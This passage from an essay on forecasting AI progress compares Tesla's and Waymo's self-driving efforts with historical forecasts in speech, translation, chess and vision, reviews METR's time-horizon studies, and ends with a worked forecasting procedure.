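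If Tesla's new computer was 21 times as fast as Hardware 2.5, the older computer managed only about 100 pictures a second, or 12.5 for each of eight cameras. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves 2.2 metres between pictures, compared with 0.8 metres at 36 pictures a second. Teslarati quotes Musk as saying in 2018 that the new computer would let Tesla run every camera at full resolution with a complex network, which implies that the cars of 2016 could not.

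The margin disappears quickly. 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026) gives the newer cameras as 5 megapixels.

| What the car runs | TOPS needed |
|---|---|
| Eight 1.2-megapixel cameras, 2019 network | 10 |
| Eight 5-megapixel cameras, same network | 42 |
| The same cameras, ten times the operations per pixel | 420 |

The tenfold larger network is an assumption, since Tesla does not publish the size of its networks. It would need almost six times the useful speed of Hardware 3, and it would do only part of the work. *Performance Implications of Multi-Chiplet Neural Processing Units on Autonomous Driving Perception* (2024) models Tesla's perception software as four successive stages that use different networks, and planning needs further computing.

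Memory of the past adds a separate cost. Suppose that the program reduces each picture to 100 positions, stores ten sets of pictures a second, and uses a transformer with 20 layers and 1,000 numbers per position. Every second then adds 8 × 10 × 100 = 8,000 positions. If the program keeps its earlier results and compares only the new positions with the stored ones, attention takes

8,000 × 8,000 × 4,000 × 20 ≈ 5 trillion operations a second

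for each second it remembers. (The 4,000 is the cost of comparing one pair of positions in one layer.) Ten seconds of memory take about 50 TOPS and a minute about 300. A program that recomputed everything for each new picture would do far worse, because its cost would grow with the square of the time.

### The limit nobody advertised

When Musk gave up on Hardware 3, he blamed its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from main memory, rather than the number of operations it could perform. Each Hardware 3 accelerator has 32 megabytes of its own fast memory. It can keep a small convolutional network's weights there and reuse them across the whole image, but it has to fetch a larger network's weights from main memory repeatedly. Fetching a billion one-byte weights 36 times a second takes 36 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

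A data centre can fetch the weights once and apply them to a batch of 256 pictures. A car with eight cameras would take 0.9 seconds to collect 256 pictures, and at 100 kilometres an hour it would travel 25 metres in that time. Tesla therefore designed Hardware 3 to process pictures one at a time.

Storing a history of what the car has sensed also uses bandwidth. With the transformer above, each second of history takes up 320 megabytes, and the program has to read all of it ten times a second. Ten seconds of history need 32 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, and a minute needs 192. A minute would also take 19 gigabytes of storage, more than the 16 that each AI4 chip has. A program can save most of this bandwidth and storage by keeping only a short list of road users, but it then loses anything its designers didn't think to include.

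In 2019 Tesla gave Hardware 3's bandwidth as 68 gigabytes a second, which Bannon called healthy but not ridiculous. In December 2026 Musk said that it should have been a third of AI4's but was about an eighth, because of a fault in a part of the chip that another company had designed. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) takes AI4's bandwidth as 224 gigabytes a second, which puts Hardware 3's at 28, about 40% of the published figure. Other reports give 384 for AI4, which would put Hardware 3's at 48. The hypothetical billion-weight network would have fitted within 68 gigabytes a second but not within 28.

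So a fault may explain why Hardware 3 fell short of its design, but it does not show that the design would have been enough, or explain why Hardware 2 failed. Musk did not say when Tesla found the fault, and the company had previously attributed the shortfall to needing more computing than it expected.

### Waymo's maps and service areas

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, chose an easier version of the task. Its cars carry passengers without a human driver, but only in areas it has mapped in detail. They also use lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses, along with radar and cameras.

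A map gives the car information about the road in advance. If it shows where a traffic light hangs, the program can closely examine a patch of 200 by 200 pixels, less than 1% of a 5-megapixel picture. Lidar measures distances that a camera-only program has to infer. Both reduce the inference needed, but a comparison with Tesla doesn't show by how much, because the two companies' cars also differ in software and service area.

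Waymo limits its cars to mapped areas, much as researchers restricted their demonstrations in the 1950s and 1960s, but Waymo sells the restricted version. Musk objects that a "neighborhood-by-neighborhood solution" is very difficult to maintain. Waymo's growth is reasonable evidence against this. The company can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, though it takes longer where no rules for such services exist, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. Oh reports that its weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. On 4 November 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to Sacra. Its service areas are still limited; in Nashville, for example, teenagers can ride within 50 square miles.

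Waymo's own forecast was too optimistic, but not by decades. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million". FutureSearch points out that weekly driverless miles had meanwhile grown from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million. If there were 500,000 rides a week in the second quarter and the miles per ride stayed the same, that growth implies about 770,000 rides a week.

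Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries over 270 million miles, or about three per million miles. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets. American investigators have looked into how the cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco has complained of stuck vehicles, according to AllMind's *Waymo’s skyrocketing ridership in one chart*. A program can recognise a stationary school bus correctly and still respond wrongly, because it must also apply the rule about passing one.

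### Why Tesla's forecast failed

Too little computing is clearly part of the explanation, since Tesla has declared two of its own computers inadequate. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because cars with Hardware 4 (AI4) have been on the road since early 2023 and their owners still had to supervise them in December 2026. Tesla maintains that AI4 is enough. Electrek asks why the company then plans an AI4 Plus, and Musk replies that the old memory chips are going out of date. Tesla's driverless taxis in Texas partly support the claim that AI4 is enough. According to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, 476 were registered by 22 September 2026, and Elluswamy says customers will get the same software. But running a service in a few places is a smaller task than the one Tesla described in 2016.

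A shortage of data is a weaker explanation, because Waymo was years ahead of Tesla in carrying passengers without a driver. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* argued in 2021 that autonomy needs massive amounts of data, and that Tesla has far more cars than Waymo to collect it with. If a network needs 1,000 examples of a situation that arises once in 10 million miles, Waymo would take 32 years to collect them at 6 million miles a week. Tesla has 1.7 million paying users, and would take 14 months if each drives 100 miles a week with the software on. Either the examples matter less than this suggests, or Waymo's maps, sensors and simulators make up for having fewer of them.

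Musk denies that his cars' sensors are unsuitable. He called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 (CleanTechnica, 2019), and in 2025 he said that people drive "without shooting lasers out of their eyes". He added that he had nothing against the technology, since he had overseen the building of a lidar for docking spacecraft. His argument shows that cameras are enough for a human brain, but not that they are enough for a 72-TOPS computer. By Moravec's estimate, the brain does about as many operations a second as that computer but has far more memory. Tesla's own changes to its sensors also count against the 2016 claim. In the announcement, Tesla praised the radar for seeing through fog and "even the car ahead", but it later switched the radar off. Musk promised in 2019 that the cars would need no new sensors, and in 2026 he said that they would need new cameras. It is still unclear whether they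 need lidar.

The remaining explanation is that demonstrations hardly measure reliability. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles, so there is one death for every 80 million miles. Imagine a car a hundred times as dangerous, with a death every 800,000 miles. Its chance of getting through the 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without one is

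1 − 2,800 ÷ 800,000 = 99.65%.

The drive that Musk promised for 2017 would therefore not have shown whether the car was safer than a human driver. He later advised sceptics to let the car drive them around and count the necessary interventions, but that test has the same weakness. Showing with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer deaths than the average driver would take about 240 million miles without a death. Crashes with injuries are much more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles, which is why Waymo can argue from 270 million miles that its cars are safer.

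The need to handle rare events explains the most, and it also helps explain the shortage of computing. A car that has to outperform human drivers must handle events that happen once in a million miles, which a car that only has to complete one trip can ignore. It therefore needs the larger networks and longer memory that Hardware 3 could not run. Tesla's designers set a goal of 50 TOPS per chip and a limit of 40 watts, and they comfortably beat the speed goal. They could not measure how much computing the rare events would take, because no car had yet driven well enough to face them without human help.

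Musk has acknowledged his reputation as "the boy who cried wolf". In January 2025 he said that only "an excess of caution" was holding Tesla back. He forecast unsupervised driving in several American cities that year and across the country in 2026, and said that only regulation was likely to limit this. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin that June, but with a Tesla employee in each car. Tesla says that the version it began releasing on 21 November 2026 handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous one.

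## How to predict when a task becomes compute-dominated

Forecasts of how much computing a task will need work best when the task is already compute-dominated, meaning that computing and data help more than hand-written knowledge. Predicting when a task will reach that point is harder. The table compares the main forecasts described so far. The errors are approximate because the first system to succeed never did exactly the task the forecaster had in mind.

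| Forecast | Method | Task assumed | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Scaling up a demonstration | Translation in important fields within five years | ALPAC saw no prospect of it in 1966 | Decades |
| Licklider, 1960 | Judgement, without a calculation | 2,000 words of clear dictation by 1965 | Continuous dictation on sale in 1997 | About 30 years |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Argument from missing knowledge | Fully automatic translation of human quality | Language models now translate his own counterexample | Right for decades, but he said "never" |
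| Papert, 1966 | Dividing the work into parts | Naming tools and cups by the end of August | Networks named objects in ordinary photographs from 2012 | About 45 years |
| Newell's group, 1971 | Budget for a written specification | 1,000 words with an artificial grammar by 1976 | Harpy passed on time | Computing ten times too high |
| Moravec, 1976 | Comparison with the brain | Brain-sized computing for $1 million by 1986 | It would have cost about $10 billion | Price 10,000 times too low |
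| Reddy, 1988 | Extending measured progress | Large-vocabulary dictation before 2000 | On sale in 1997 | None |
| Moravec, 1998 | Comparison with the retina | Brain-sized computing for $1,000 in the 2020s | One data-centre chip has similar power | Speed about right, price too low |
| Moore, 2003 | Straight line on a graph | No errors after 600,000 hours of speech or more | Whisper got 10% of words wrong after 680,000 | The line bent well above zero |
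| Tesla, 2016 | Equipment chosen before the software existed | Driving anywhere without supervision | Owners still supervised in December 2026 | At least nine years |
| Waymo, 2025 | Extending its own growth | A million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Over half a million in November | Up to a factor of two |

The forecasts by Newell's group, Reddy and Waymo were close to correct. Each concerned a restricted task, and the restrictions still applied when the result came in. Restricting the task was not enough by itself, since Licklider also asked only for clear dictation, but he had no working recogniser to improve. Newell's group could start from Reddy's 100-word program, and Reddy and Waymo could measure how fast their own systems were improving. Moravec's 1998 forecast held up because it covered only the hardware, not what people would manage to do with it.

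### A chess calculation that came close

In his 1988 address, Reddy also calculated how fast a chess machine would have to be to look 12 moves ahead in three minutes, counting each player's turn as one move.

1. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, sequences of 12 moves.
2. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them. If a move lets the opponent take the queen for nothing, the program can reject it after finding that one reply, without examining the others. If the program always tries the best move first, about 2 × 35^6 = 3.7 billion positions remain.
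3. The same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, so the program stores its results and looks them up. With both savings, Reddy arrived at about 3 billion positions.
4. Three billion positions in 180 seconds is roughly 17 million a second.

Deep Thought, which beat a grandmaster that year, searched about 700,000 positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that Deep Blue averaged 126 million a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match with Kasparov. Hsu (1999) gives the better-known figure of 200 million as its sustained speed. In three minutes, Deep Blue looked 12.2 moves ahead on average along every line, almost exactly the depth Reddy had chosen, but it searched at least seven times his number of positions.

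Deep Blue used most of the extra computing to look further ahead where one side had few sensible replies. It followed such lines for up to about 40 moves, and its designers found that this typically made the search two moves shallower everywhere else. By Hsu's figures, searching four moves deeper multiplies the number of positions by up to a thousand, so searching two moves deeper multiplies it by about 32. Without the longer lines, a search to depth 12 might have needed only about 4 million positions a second. Reddy had allowed enough computing for the search he described, but the machine that beat Kasparov also needed enough to follow these longer lines.

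Beating Kasparov also took more than speed. The 1996 version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, three to six times Reddy's figure, and lost the match 4 to 2. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but Campbell and colleagues write that they spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. The function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000.

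A rough calculation suggests how much each change contributed. The team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points on the Elo scale of chess ratings, so going from 75 million positions a second to 126 million should have added about 45. The match score rose from 2 out of 6 to 3.5 out of 6, which corresponds to a gain of about 180 points against the same opponent. Twelve games are far too few to measure this properly, but the result fits the team's view that knowledge was the weaker part.

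The calculation was possible because chess has closed rules. A program can generate every legal move, the board contains all the information it needs, and nothing outside the game can change the result. Counting positions therefore covers the whole search, without the unfamiliar accents or shadows that add work in speech and vision. Programs also played rated games, so there was a record of how much stronger they became with each increase in speed.

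However, closed rules do not determine how good an unfinished position is or what a clever opponent will do. Even in chess, coping with an opponent who adapts was a hidden requirement. Hsu describes a 1984 match in which David Levy, a chess master about as strong as the program Cray Blitz, played to the program's weaknesses and won 4–0. Kasparov did much the same in the last two games of his 1996 match.

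Reddy's figure turned out to be too high once methods improved. According to a study cited in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. That computer had a 100-megahertz processor and could execute at most about 100 million instructions a second. Hsu estimated that Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 8 trillion, or 80,000 times as many.

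### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods that can use ever more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In Sutton's account, researchers work as if the supply of computing were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the task into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls, and a rival approach based on search or learning overtakes them. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

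The history of speech recognition supports the rule better than it supports Sutton's version of that history. Harpy won the Defense Department's 1970s speech competition with many hand-written rules, although Sutton writes that statistical methods won it. Those methods took over only about ten years later. Hsu writes that after the 1996 defeat, the Deep Blue team put chess knowledge first and speed second, whereas Sutton presents Deep Blue as a victory for massive search.

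The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He thinks that human knowledge has moved to less visible places:

- People design the network. A convolutional network recognises a cup anywhere in the picture because its designers built that in, and learning it would take far more computing.
- People choose and label the training pictures, which is another way of telling the program what they know.
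- People design chips for particular kinds of network, so a new kind may need new chips.

Brooks also objects to the amount of data and power that networks use. Children can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions, and by his figures a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. He concludes that one should compare all the resources each approach requires, including human work.

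AlexNet illustrates Brooks's point about networks, since sharing filters cut the number of weights in its first layer about 3,000-fold. Transformers for images have less of this structure built in and gain more from very large training runs, which fits Sutton's argument. Brooks's point about labels has also weakened, because models can now learn from captions that people wrote for other purposes. His advice to count the human work would still have helped the early forecasters. Harpy's computing budget, for example, didn't include the work of writing its grammar.

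Neither essay can be used to predict when a task will become compute-dominated. Moravec believed something close to the Bitter Lesson in 1976, and his forecast was still far too early. Sutton says that computing became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". In vision, finding that means and collecting the pictures for it took decades, and his rule provides no way to estimate such a delay.

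### How much progress computing explains

Thompson, Ge and Manso tried to measure how much more computing improves performance. For five fields, they plotted performance against computing, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase in computing, and fitted a straight line. The share of the variation in performance that computing "explains" is 100% if every result lies on the line, and 0% if the line predicts performance no better than the average does.

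| Field | Observations | Variation explained | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 104 | 49% | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% | 6.7 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 85% | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

In each field, steady improvement took exponentially more computing. That gives a forecaster something to work with. Meteorologists would like to divide the atmosphere into blocks one kilometre wide and model more of what happens in each, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing. That is 3.3 tenfold increases, so the line predicts an improvement of

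3.3 × ⅓ ≈ 1.1 degrees

in a three-day forecast, whose average error was 3.0 degrees in 2017.

The percentages are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. Computing power and the quality of the methods both rose year after year, so a line fitted to performance against computing power also includes gains from better programs. Thompson and colleagues rely on experiments by engineers to show that computing itself helps. The American weather service, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. But these experiments don't show how much of the progress over the years came from computing and how much from better methods. Thompson and colleagues attribute only 12% of the variation in chess performance to everything except computing, which is hard to reconcile with a 1994 personal computer playing at Kasparov's level.

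The oil figures combine two steady trends, each of which implies an impossible change in BP's success rate. The rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing but fell by 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. Over those 21 years, computing would have added 228 points to the success rate and geology would have taken away 294, but a percentage cannot change by more than 100 points. The team also had to drop three other oil companies because their data were too few or too erratic, and it found usable figures for protein folding in only five of about 200 papers.

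Go is the most instructive case because computing explains the least of it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. It used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing as Deep Blue, but it also searched differently, using a method introduced in 2006, and it learned to judge positions, which nobody had been able to write rules for. Hut was too pessimistic and Dostert too optimistic because both assumed that the larger task would have to be done with the method they knew.

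When the data begin, people in all five fields already had a method that could use more computing. The lines therefore describe what happens after a task becomes compute-dominated and can't be used to predict when it will.

### Brain-based conditions

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending past trends fails just when it matters most, before machines can do a task at all. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. An economist who extended that table would have expected better versions of the same abilities. For tasks that machines cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the brain and lists conditions that should be enough to match it:

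1. Computing of 10^15 FLOP/s to run the program.
2. Training compute of 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain uses in about 30 years.
3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to contain the brain's, which takes much less than 10^45 FLOP to find. That is his upper limit on the useful computing evolution could have done.
4. As much training data as a person takes in while growing up.

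Developers could already meet the conditions on computing and data for most tasks, he writes, so the algorithm must be what was missing. He estimates that all AI research so far had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, and expected that to rise a thousandfold by 2030. If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each tenfold step between 10^30 and 10^45, the chance of finding it by then is

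3 ÷ 15 = 20%.

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about the algorithm. Starting from 10^26 gives 3 ÷ 19, or 16%. Someone who thinks researchers search much more cleverly than evolution, and that 10^35 will certainly be enough, would get 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. McCarthy had raised the same problem of the missing method with Moravec in 1976. Erdil at least treats it as a separate condition and quantifies it.

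For a single skill, the conditions are also far too strict. Training AlexNet took about a two-millionth of 10^24 FLOP. By Erdil's account, the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2023, so a forecaster who waited for that would have predicted 11 years too late that machines could name objects in photographs. The conditions are more useful as a warning against assuming that the hardware is already fast enough. Tesla's Hardware 3 had a useful speed of 72 trillion simple operations a second, about a fourteenth of Erdil's figure for the brain. Driving does not need the whole brain, but the comparison gave little reason to promise in 2019 that only the software had to improve.

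Erdil accepts that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to predict how fast machines will improve at a task they already do passably. That fits Reddy's success with dictation.

### Time horizons and messy tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a trend that can be extrapolated for a much wider range of work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they gave AI models software and research tasks and timed skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

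On these tasks, each doubling in length divides a model's odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a time horizon of 100 minutes therefore has about a 35% chance of completing a 200-minute task and a 65% chance of completing a 50-minute one. For an 80% chance, the task has to be about 20 minutes long, a fifth of the horizon. If the same curve held all the way to 99%, the task could last only about half a minute, so the forecast changes greatly when a job allows only one failure in a hundred. METR has not measured that point, because doing so would take many more very short tasks.

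METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing sets of tests and for Tesla's driving software. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew about as fast. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one such test, so the difficulty there was often seeing and pointing. According to Epoch AI, the test's tasks took people a median of only 112 seconds, and people succeeded on about 73% of them when the best systems managed a little over 40%.

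Tesla's software improved much more slowly, doubling how long it drove between failures about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, a car a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver would need 11 years to become as safe. The 25-fold gain that Tesla claimed for its November 2026 version would equal nearly eight years of that progress, if Tesla measured the same thing.

Length does not always predict difficulty. On questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for clips under two minutes and 67% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR therefore gave no time horizon for video. It also warned that tests are easier for AI models than real work because people build them to be cheap to run and score.

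The original study had already found that models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, unlike ordinary work, its usual tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times knew no more about the project than a new employee would, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a newcomer's day of work than to an experienced colleague's. In follow-up work, models did substantially worse when METR scored their results as a whole instead of with an automatic test.

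The horizon is also only an average. GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Something besides length made the failed tasks too hard, and a forecaster would need to know what it was.

Unwritten knowledge may be one obstacle. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 40%. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR suspected several causes, including that a model lacks the unstated knowledge a codebase's regular programmers have, such as why a strange piece of code is there and which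 solutions other contributors will reject. This knowledge is context in the same sense as John's toy box, but METR did not vary it separately, so its share of the delay is unknown.

The result soon became outdated. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) judged the data unreliable because many more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who expect AI to help them most are the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. People who used Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training program got as far in 4.4 hours as people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. The task was self-contained and had an obvious score, the running time, so it lacked most of what made the earlier work messy.

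By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR called any time horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models lagged on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

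One reason some tasks become compute-dominated and others don't is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the answers. This training uses a lot of computing and little human work. No program can check whether a research question is a good choice, and it may take years to find out.

### A procedure

These cases suggest a way to make a forecast.

1. **Describe the unrestricted task.** Write down who will use the system, in what surroundings, how quickly it must answer and how many errors they will accept.
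2. **Remove the restrictions.** Take the best existing system and list everything that makes its test easier than the real task. Remove each restriction in turn, then all of them together, and measure the errors every time. The results can be surprising, as when Hearsay-II lost more from a freer grammar than from a larger vocabulary.
3. **Vary the computing and data.** On the least restricted test available, run the same method at several sizes, over at least a hundredfold range. If errors fall steadily without new hand-written rules, the task is compute-dominated. If they do not, there is no basis for a date.
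4. **State a range.** Extend the trend in more than one plausible way, and assume both slow and fast growth in computing.

A forecaster in 2012 might have wanted to predict when machines would transcribe telephone conversations as well as careful professionals. The older recognisers got 27.4% of words wrong on Switchboard after training on 309 hours of speech, and 18.6% after about 2,000 hours. The target would have been the 5.1% error rate that IBM later measured for people.

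Switchboard's speakers are all strangers discussing a set topic. In 2017 IBM's recogniser made 1.87 times as many errors on calls between friends and relatives as it did on Switchboard. The forecaster could have measured this ratio in 2012, and if it was the same then, the starting error rate for such calls is 18.6% × 1.87 = 34.8%. The human error rate on these calls is 6.8%.

Going from 309 hours to 2,000 is 0.81 of a tenfold increase, and it removed 8.8 points. That makes 10.85 points for each tenfold increase. If the line stays straight, Switchboard needs

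(18.6 − 5.1) ÷ 10.85 ≈ 1.24

further tenfold increases, or 17 times as much speech. But errors may instead fall by a constant proportion, in this case 38% for each tenfold increase. Switchboard then needs 2.7 tenfold increases, or about 500 times as much.

The dates below assume that computing has to grow in proportion to the hours of speech. The later dates use Moravec's rate of tenfold growth every five years. The earlier ones assume that computing doubles every year, the rate Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs since 1990.

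| Conversations | Errors in 2012 | Target | Increase needed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (Switchboard) | 18.6% | 5.1% | 17 to 500 times | 2016 to 2026 |
| Friends and relatives | 34.8% | 6.8% | 380 to 2,600 times | 2021 to 2029 |

Removing a single restriction moves the early date by five years and multiplies the smallest increase by 22. It also shows that data might run out before computing does. The lowest estimate is 34,000 hours of transcribed conversation, which would take one person about 120 working years to type at six hours per hour of speech. The highest is 5 million hours, which would take about 18,000 years.

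Microsoft's recogniser reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard in August 2017, which was within the forecast range, but largely by luck. The forecast was wrong about how the improvement would come. Microsoft used neural networks and roughly 2,000 hours of conversation, the same amount the older recognisers had used, whereas a company that followed the forecast would have spent a great deal on transcription. Two measurements are also too few to show a steady trend. Moore had more in 2003, and the trend he found still did not stay steady.

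In 1966, the procedure would have prevented a bad forecast for vision by stopping at once, since Papert had no program to test. But it would also have given no date in 2011, a year before AlexNet, because the programs then leading the ImageNet contest relied on features their designers had chosen. Anyone who wants warning of such a change has to use an argument like Erdil's and accept a very wide range of estimates.

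The most serious errors made by driverless cars are too rare to measure at several levels of computing. A forecaster can measure minor errors instead, but those may fall at a different rate as computing increases.

Finally, a forecaster can only remove restrictions that somebody has noticed. The example above leaves out the overlap between speakers in Switchboard's test and training recordings.
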